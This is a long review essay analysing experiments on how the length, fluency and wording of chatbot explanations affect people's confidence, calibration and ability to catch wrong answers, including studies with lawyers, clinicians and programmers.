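Suppose a model gives ten answers. A user is 90% confident in five of them, of which three are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The user's calibration error is

0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.25.

The model's own confidence is 70% for five answers, four of which are right, and 30% for another five, one of which is right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the calibration gap is 0.15.

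The discrimination gap is the difference between how well users and the model can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

If a user rates two right answers at 90% and 60% and two wrong answers at 80% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the user scores 0.75. If the model's confidence is higher for both right answers than for either wrong one, the model scores 1, and the discrimination gap is 0.25.

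If a user added ten points to every rating, their calibration error would change but their discrimination score would stay at 0.75. Anything that raises confidence equally in right and wrong answers has the same effect.

With the default explanations, Steyvers and colleagues found these results:

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
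|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they were judging. Their calibration was much worse than the models' on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because people were overconfident, but only a little worse on the trivia.

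The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would have. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A person who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2. Its accuracy was 50% on the chosen questions and 51% on the full set, yet people's calibration error was largest for that model.

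### More words and more confidence

Longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. Across the three models, the factor was 25 for long explanations over short ones, and above 100 for short explanations over those that gave no reasons. An effect of length is therefore likely, but Bayes factors don't measure how many percentage points it adds to confidence.

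People who read 7 to 13 times as many words became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about four times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one.

Both scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers added "I am sure" or "I am not sure" without regard to whether the answers were correct, so the wording raised or lowered people's ratings regardless of accuracy. The default explanations didn't have this problem, and discrimination with them was about 0.59 to 0.60.

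The explanations also differed in content. One physics question asked what two carts have in common immediately after a moving cart hits a lighter, stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Its short, confident explanation was that collisions conserve velocity, which is false. In the long one, it cited conservation of momentum and noted that carts of different mass won't have the same momentum or kinetic energy, which helps rule out the other options. In the short explanation that expressed doubt, the model named a different option as correct.

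A reader would have good grounds for trusting the long explanation of the carts more, so some of the added confidence may be a response to better reasons rather than to length. But if better reasons had appeared mainly with right answers, longer explanations should have helped readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They didn't, perhaps because the models could write equally plausible reasons for their wrong answers, or because readers without specialist knowledge couldn't tell the difference. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the answers either.

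### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Expressions of certainty strongly affected people's ratings. The model's own confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether it is right. A chatbot could therefore write "I am not sure" when its confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high, which would give readers information that the length of an explanation doesn't provide.

Steyvers and colleagues used their existing ratings to estimate the benefit of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" explanations when it was above 65% but no higher than 75%, and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%.

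People's calibration error was lower than with the default explanations, falling from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose to 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689 respectively. The models still discriminated better than people did, but the gap shrank by between a third and two-thirds.

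These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gave a calibration error of 0.203 and discrimination of 0.649, so a little over half of each improvement remained. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

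Another experiment with 81 people supports the result. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the researchers selected ratings in the same way. Discrimination was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, again well above the scores for the default explanations.

### More reasons for the same recommendation

Other researchers have changed the length while keeping more of the content fixed. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants saw a candidate's education and experience scores and ten past hiring decisions, and earned money for correctly predicting whether the candidate was hired. They made one prediction alone, then a final one after seeing an AI recommendation.

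One group saw only the recommendation. A second saw a brief version with the recommendation and one reason, and a third saw an extensive version that added two more reasons after the first. In the paper's example, the brief text has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180.

After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third score, for personality, and learned that the AI did not have it. The table shows how often their final decisions agreed with the AI:

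| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra information about personality | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Tripling the explanation's length made no reliable difference. When participants knew more than the AI did, a brief explanation raised agreement by 4 percentage points, and adding two more reasons raised it by only another 0.4. People still rejected nearly a fifth of the recommendations, so a lack of room for agreement to rise does not fully explain the small effect. The larger effect of having any explanation is consistent with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

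This test isolates length better than the one by Steyvers and colleagues, because the long text contains the short one. But the long text also gives more arguments. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, students with little at stake were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whereas the hiring managers were paid for accuracy and could compare the AI's reasons with past decisions. They may have judged that the additional reasons mostly repeated the first. In the example, all three reasons compare the candidate with the same few past cases.

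Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, found that the benefit of length levels off. They gave people explanations in Japanese for an AI's choice of route. People accepted more recommendations with explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000. The researchers estimate that 100 Japanese characters equal about 50 English words. Length did not affect ratings of trust.

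A threshold of around 50 words could reconcile the three sets of results. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the short explanations had 24 to 34 words and the long ones 64 to 115, which puts them on either side of the threshold. Both versions in the hiring example are above it. This is speculative, because the experiments used different tasks and languages, and people choosing a route may care about different things from people judging whether a physics answer is correct.

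*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a weaker test, an experiment with about 400 people. Answers that the chatbot adapted to the user's context were 21 words longer than the others. Across participants, the average length of the answers did not predict how much the chatbot persuaded them. But the researchers had not set out to vary length, and a difference of 21 words may be too small to matter.

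None of these experiments added empty wording to a chatbot's explanation, as Weisberg and colleagues did with explanations in psychology, so they can't show whether people would become more confident if a chatbot used more words to give the same reasons.

### Noticing that an answer is wrong

Confidence is easier to study than the ability to catch errors, which requires enough wrong answers at each length. The experiment in which Friedman and colleagues had professionals judge a chatbot's reasoning shows the difficulty. They adapted its 15 problems from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. GPT-5 wrote the answers, which had between 42 and 150 words, with a median of 70. The researchers divided them into the shortest, middle and longest thirds, and estimated how often people judged them correctly:

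| Length | Rejected a wrong answer | 95% interval | Accepted a right answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% | 53–85% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% | 72–88% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% | 54–93% |

When answers were short, people accepted 75% of the wrong ones and 72% of the right ones. Taken at face value, this means they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. With medium-length answers, they accepted 46% of the wrong ones and 81% of the right ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" that gives readers enough reasoning to examine without overwhelming them.

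The intervals are too wide to establish this. A 40% rate of catching wrong answers falls inside all three. The correct intervals may be even wider, because the statistical model accounted for differences between questions but not between people, each of whom judged all 15 answers.

The seven wrong answers also average only two or three per length, so a single item can change the result a lot. Suppose people caught three medium-length errors 40%, 45% and 77% of the time, for an average of 54%. If the researchers had used another item with a 40% rate instead of the easiest one, the average would have been 42%. Adjusting for differences between questions doesn't solve this when there are so few questions and each appeared at only one length.

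The errors were also unusual, because Friedman and colleagues left the reasoning intact and changed only the final conclusion. One item asked whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on an assumption about its history. The reasoning explained that it doesn't, because the statement concerns only the present. In an item with a planted error, reasoning like this would be followed by the opposite conclusion. The reader then had to notice the contradiction at the end, and one participant described such a "switch". When a chatbot makes its own mistake, it may give reasons that support the wrong conclusion, leaving no contradiction to notice.

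*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) instead placed errors inside the reasoning. People who agreed with the model's conclusion and trusted it more tended to detect fewer of these errors. This is a correlation, and missing an error could also lead someone to agree. Still, it suggests that results for contradictory conclusions may not apply to flawed reasoning.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a model's own mistakes. Some participants saw the full reasoning that the model DeepSeek R1 produced before answering difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and others saw a summary of it. People with the full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, compared with 66% and 51% for people with the summary. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so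 these differences could be due to chance. Summarizing also removes content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The results from Steyvers and colleagues deserve more weight than these smaller studies on whether length helps people catch errors, because their participants judged the same answers at several lengths. Their long explanations were close in length to the medium ones used by Friedman and colleagues, yet people were no better at telling right from wrong with them than with nine-word statements. This is evidence against that length being best in general. A moderate amount of text could still help with logic problems, where a careful reader can check each step without outside knowledge.

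Even people who correctly doubt an answer may not know what to replace it with. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants rated each of the model's multiple-choice answers and then chose their own. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people better at judging its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate.

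## Wrong chatbot answers that come with fuller explanations

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained mistakes. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied such mistakes and how easily programmers miss them. They gave 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the accepted human ones. ChatGPT made at least one error in 52% of its answers. That rate is for a model several generations old, but the study also recorded how wordy the answers were and what programmers thought of them.

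The researchers found that 77% of ChatGPT's answers contained repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary background. Its answers averaged 266 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 214 for the human answers. If the accepted human answers were mostly correct, a reader who chose the longer answer would often have chosen the worse one.

Among ChatGPT's own answers, however, wordiness sometimes went with being right:

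| Questions | Answers without errors | Wordy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 55% | 84% |
| Least viewed | 42% | 72% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 53% | 83% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 42% | 71% |

Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model's training data covered popular and older subjects better, so it had more to say about them and was more likely to be right. The figures are averages for whole groups of questions, so they don't show that the wordier of two answers to similar questions was more likely to be right. The pattern also disappears when the questions are grouped by type. How-to answers were wordy much more often than debugging answers (87% against 60%), but about equally likely to be free of errors (47% against 45%).

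### Twelve programmers and their reasons

To see whether programmers noticed the errors, the researchers recruited 11 students and one professional engineer. Each had 20 minutes to answer up to eight questions by comparing a ChatGPT answer with a human one in the same format. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. Participants could run code and search the web, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They made 56 comparisons.

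Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, compared with about 63% of all the ChatGPT answers available. They preferred only about 20 ChatGPT answers, so the difference amounts to about three answers and is weak evidence that errors made the answers more attractive.

When the researchers asked the 12 participants why they had believed wrong answers, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Six said they lacked expertise, although people who knew a topic better were not reliably better at catching errors in it. Four said they liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language. One participant said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

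These reasons suggest that fuller answers hid the errors, but the participants' ratings barely support this. On a five-point scale, they rated ChatGPT's answers 3.98 for comprehensiveness and the human answers 3.89, which is not a reliable difference. They also rated ChatGPT's answers as less concise and much less correct (3.21 compared with 4.41). People may not know why they missed an error, and may settle on a plausible reason when asked. Time pressure could also have contributed to the missed errors, since participants spent only about four minutes on average on each pair of answers.

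Tone is another possible influence. In a separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than the human ones on a measure of confident language and used tentative words 10% less often. Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinion of the chatbot could have affected their choices. Twelve people and eight questions are too few to separate these influences from the effect of a fuller explanation.

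### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gives stronger evidence, because its researchers controlled whether an answer came with an explanation. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. One participant said more explanation would make it easier to rely on the answer. Participants also looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

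In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using real chatbots. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident in their own final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question. An explanation of a wrong answer can therefore mislead people and discourage them from asking the question that might expose the error.

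The sources probably helped because some people followed the links and checked the answers. If people had only taken the links as a sign of quality, they should have relied more on wrong answers too. But checking takes effort, and people rarely clicked on sources in an earlier study of AI search that the paper cites. The benefit could therefore be smaller in ordinary use than in an experiment where people's only task is to find the right answer.

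Adding an explanation doesn't always make a wrong answer more acceptable. Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied on wrong answers less when they came with these explanations than when they came with consistent ones or none at all.

The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on explanations, because the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves. They used contradictions the chatbots happened to produce, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. People might have doubted those three answers anyway. But a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that contradictions could reduce it.

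### Five ways to present an answer

An explanation could still be useful if it raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. The study by Palod and colleagues can be used to test this because it included three groups besides those that saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning or a summary of it. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued in up to 250 words that the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

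The questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers recruited high school graduates, who would know enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement of whether the model was right.

Palod and colleagues report each group's precision, which is the share of the answers people accepted that were right, and recall, which is the share of the right answers that people accepted. Because half of all the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

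wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For one-sided explanations, recall was 75.0% and precision 56.2%, so people accepted 0.750 × 0.438 ÷ 0.562 ≈ 58% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
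| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the calculated ones by no more than about a point and a half.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, compared with no explanation. Showing the full reasoning raised them by 15 and 2. Palod and colleagues conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The figures don't fit this description well, since an explanation that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

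The paper also states that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw two-sided explanations. People who saw no explanation judged 53.8% correctly.

Palod and colleagues also claim that the full reasoning and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, every kind of explanation reduced false trust, from 47% without an explanation to between 41% and 44% with each of the four kinds. They attribute the 47% to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have had much the same knowledge.

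None of this establishes that the explanations helped. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The groups differed by at most about 12 points in how often they accepted wrong answers, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups of that size. The gains of 14 and 15 points for right answers are slightly more convincing, but judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

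The experiment with 308 people is therefore better evidence that explanations make wrong answers more acceptable. The phrase "persuasive but not informative" is also better supported by the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues than by these results, because longer explanations in that experiment raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The results may disagree partly because the tasks differ, since a mathematical argument is easier to check from the text alone than a stated fact.

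People accepted more wrong answers when these came with one-sided explanations of up to 250 words than when they came with two-sided explanations of up to 500 words or with the full reasoning, which runs to several hundred words in the paper's example. The groups were small, so this order could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the length of an explanation mattered more than its argument.

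### Feeling helped by an explanation

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes most often for one-sided explanations (83%), followed by two-sided explanations (72%), summaries (64%) and the full reasoning (57%). The one-sided explanations came from a different model, which was told to defend the original model's answer.

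The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often the answers were right when people found an explanation helpful and when they didn't:

| Explanation | Accepted if helpful | Accepted if unhelpful | Right if helpful | Right if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 87% | 36% | 55% | 44% |
| Summary | 77% | 25% | 52% | 47% |
| One-sided | 69% | 50% | 51% | 47% |
| Two-sided | 60% | 51% | 53% | 43% |

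When people found the full reasoning helpful, the answer was 11 points more likely to be right, but they were 51 points more likely to accept it. Helpfulness was a weak sign of accuracy, and people seem to have relied on it far more than they should have. The mismatch was even greater for summaries. The differences in acceptance and accuracy were about the same size only for two-sided explanations.

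The order of the questions could also explain the result. Participants judged the answer before rating its explanation, just as the mock jurors gave a verdict before rating the expert's testimony, so accepting the answer gave them a reason to call its explanation helpful. Asking about helpfulness first would show whether people find the explanation helpful before they decide, though the question might then influence their decision.

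### Arguments for and against

In one of the exam problems, the model had to choose the value of an integral from four options, and it chose correctly. In the two-sided explanation, the case for its answer shows how to simplify the integral using a symmetry and then solve it in steps. The case against lists mistakes that someone could make along the way, such as getting the sign of one term wrong, which would lead to another of the four options.

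This answer contains no mistakes, so the case against it lists only possible ones. The case against a wrong answer might include a real one. A reader who can tell "this step could go wrong" from "this step is wrong" would then have some evidence about whether to accept the answer. Palod and colleagues didn't test whether readers made this distinction, or how often the model found the real mistake in a wrong answer.

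Another possibility is that objections make people more cautious. This could account for some of the advantage of two-sided explanations over one-sided ones, since people given two-sided explanations accepted fewer right answers (by 7 percentage points) as well as fewer wrong ones (by 12). But caution can't explain the whole result. People accepted 57% of answers both with two-sided explanations and with none, and the two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about as much.

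Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the study, and the model were right half the time, two-sided explanations would lead them to accept about four fewer wrong answers per 100 than the full reasoning would, and to reject about four more right ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, they would accept about one fewer wrong answer and reject seven or eight more right ones. That could still be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting a wrong answer may do much more harm than rejecting a right one, but it probably isn't for everyday questions. People would probably also trust a more accurate model more, which would change those rates.

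The benefit may depend on the reader as well. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or couldn't solve the problem:

| Participant's view of the problem | Correct judgements: no explanation | Correct judgements: two-sided | Correct judgements: full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80% | 62% | 64% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 64% | 62% |
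| Can't solve it | 47% | 57% | 59% |

People who thought they knew the solution did best with no explanation, perhaps because they compared the model's answer with their own. An explanation could only confirm a correct judgement or lead them away from it. Those who were unsure did better with either kind of explanation, and the two kinds helped almost equally. But the first row may come from very few judgements. Its 62%, for instance, could be as few as 8 correct out of 13.

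### Fluent and conversational mistakes

Fuller answers often also read more smoothly. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Curt answers are usually also short, so length as well as fluency may have affected the ratings.

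Users may give a fluent, wrong chatbot the same rating as a curt, correct one even if they notice its errors. For example, they might take two points off for the errors and add two for fluency. If they noticed no errors, equal ratings would instead mean that fluency made no difference. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to also test a fluent, correct chatbot and a curt, wrong one.

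People also found a chatbot's false information more credible when its style was more conversational, in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar described in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The replies varied in how conversational they were.

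Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style also raised trust in correct information, or whether it made people worse at telling correct information from false. The experiment also tested style rather than length, and a conversational reply can be short.

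The researchers also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the information before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may have been more suspicious from the start, which could explain part of the difference between them and the people who didn't click.

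## Lawyers and clinicians choosing between long and short answers

Most of the people who judged chatbot answers in the experiments above had no special training in the subject. Experts can check the content, so they have less need to rely on length. The neuroscience experts in the 2008 experiment, for instance, gave no extra credit for irrelevant sentences about the brain. But checking takes time, and an expert who skims two long documents may still favour the longer one.

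*JudgmentBench* tested this on 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers to each. The prompts differed only in the level requested on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, made 1,530 comparisons between versions of different quality. They preferred the better version 66.9% of the time. The excellent version typically had twice as many words as the intermediate one. The better version was almost always longer, so the lawyers would have chosen it almost every time if they had judged by length alone. But a moderate preference for length could also have produced the 66.9% figure, even if the lawyers couldn't tell which version was better.

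The lawyers probably didn't read both texts in full. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, but the median difference in length between the two texts alone was about 595 words. Each text appeared in two comparisons, which would have saved some reading. Haste doesn't seem to have made the lawyers rely on length, though, because they chose the better text, which was almost always the longer one, less often in the quicker evaluations (65%) than in the slower ones (71%).

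The most experienced lawyers had the weakest preference for these texts. Those with up to seven years' experience chose the better version about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may care less about length, or their standards for good legal work may differ from those in the prompts. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could also be due to chance.

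### Making the weaker text longer

In a follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent text and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. The prompt still asked for intermediate or good quality, but added a target length:

target = 2 × length of excellent text − original length of weaker text

If the excellent text had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 3,000. The weaker text therefore went from being 1,000 words shorter to being 1,000 words longer. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgements, each on a changed version of a pair they had judged before. The table shows how often they chose the excellent text:

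| Compared with | Judgements | Excellent text longer | Excellent text shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate text | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good text | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers divided the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a part associated with everything else, Q. Lawyers with no preference would choose the excellent text half the time, so

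before = 0.5 + Q + L.

Once the excellent text is the shorter one, length counts against it:

after = 0.5 + Q − L.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2L, and adding them gives 1 + 2Q. Therefore

L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133

Q = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070.

On this calculation, length contributed 13.3 percentage points to the original preference (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 20.5), about two-thirds of the total, and everything else contributed 7.0 (0.7 to 13.2). With texts of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. The intervals are wide because there were only 12 lawyers. They also don't account for any similarity between judgements about the same task, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

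The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that Q stays the same. But Q could easily have changed, because the weaker text was new. The prompt included instructions to be concise and avoid padding, so when the model had to write three times as many words, it may have added useful analysis.

Suppose that better content in the new text, apart from its length, made lawyers less likely to choose the excellent one by an amount g. The second equation becomes

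after = 0.5 + Q − g − L,

and L is now (26.7 − g) / 2 percentage points. If g is 10 points, L falls to 8.3 and Q rises to 12.0. If g is 26.7 points, L is zero and the lawyers had no bias towards length at all. The lawyers' choices can't show which value is right. The extra words could also have made the new text worse, in which case g is negative and the calculation underestimates the effect of length.

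The original comparisons don't settle the matter either. A larger difference in length did not strengthen the lawyers' preference:

| Difference in length | Better text chosen |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

*JudgmentBench* suggests that lawyers may be influenced by which text is longer but not by how much longer it is. This pattern doesn't clearly show that they are responding to length itself rather than substance, because more useful analysis should also have a larger effect.

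Some evidence for bias comes from the lawyers' scores when they rated texts one at a time against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The better text scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. By this measure, the longer texts contained little more of what the experts wanted. But the checklists may have been too crude to detect the improvement, since two texts of different quality got the same points on about three-quarters of the items.

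### Clinicians and safe answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* reports 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, who compared pairs of answers to clinical questions without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem. The clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but the researchers conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety.

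The clinicians' own scores are more reassuring than that conclusion. For about 5,160 comparisons, the same clinician had both chosen an answer and scored the pair. The published rates work out as follows:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When the two answers had different accuracy scores, clinicians chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time. When the harmlessness scores differed, they chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time. When the scores were equal, a clinician could reasonably choose the clearer or more detailed answer.

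These figures may make the clinicians' choices look better than they were, because the same person chose between the answers and scored them. Someone who liked an answer for its length might also have rated it as more accurate. Scores from other clinicians would be a better test.

The researchers also compared how well different features predicted the choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. The features the researchers call "surface features" reached 0.588. These included length, but also clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, which are part of an answer's quality, so the figure doesn't show how much length contributed. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups must overlap a great deal, and the answers clinicians found clear and complete were largely the ones they found accurate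 and harmless.

Comparisons between models provide little support for the paper's reported negative association between popularity and safety. In the published figures for 12 models, the rank correlation between popularity and the rate of harmlessness failures is about −0.06, or practically zero. The models also answered different sets of questions, and some had to interpret heart traces, which were especially difficult.

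More worryingly, long answers failed on harmlessness about twice as often as short ones (49.7% compared with 22.6%), so a preference for long answers could be risky. However, this may be because models write more on difficult cases. Both answers in a pair concern the same case, so the longer one is not necessarily more dangerous. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for individual models, none of which failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time.

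*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had put their own questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% more than the 3,804 for the others. But length had no reliable effect once the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer. Their estimate implies that an answer one standard deviation longer would win an otherwise even contest 53% of the time, with an interval from 48% to 58%. Clinicians may therefore have preferred certain models that also wrote more, although a small preference for length remains possible.

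About a third of the reasons clinicians gave for their choices mentioned depth and detail, compared with a fifth that mentioned accuracy. Their median time on a pair was 55 seconds, far too little to read two answers of 600 to 700 words each, so many of them may have been judging how detailed an answer looked. One clinician, however, complained that an answer was "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one.

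### Allowing for content

The apparent effect of length can depend greatly on what else an analysis includes, as votes by scientists show. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compared models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. Longer answers did better, but the association was only a little over half as strong as in public votes on general chatbot answers.

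Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes. They controlled for citations and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An answer one standard deviation longer was then 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, though this effect was not reliably different from zero. An answer with more content that the other lacked was 4.2 points more likely to win. Voters who seemed to prefer longer answers may therefore have preferred the extra content.

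The same researchers found the opposite in 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training, where an answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win. But every comparison was between the same two models. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the measured effect of length could include the effect of that model's other strengths.

### Padding that adds nothing

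Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, avoided this problem by adding words without adding content. They lengthened ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, from an average of 268 words to 755. To do this, they repeated headings and summaries, spelled out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers and copied in the paper's abstract.

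The researchers then randomly assigned 458 people with relevant expertise to rate either an original review or a padded one. All had served at the conference as reviewers or as meta-reviewers, who oversee paper reviews. They could consult the paper but had not seen the original reviews before. Padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, and original ones averaged 3.73.

The padding also raised ratings of how fully the review covered the required points, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although it covered nothing new. Ratings of how well the reviewer understood the paper rose by 0.25. Meta-reviewers gave padded reviews an extra 0.39 points overall and ordinary reviewers 0.58, but the experiment was too small to show that the two groups really differed.

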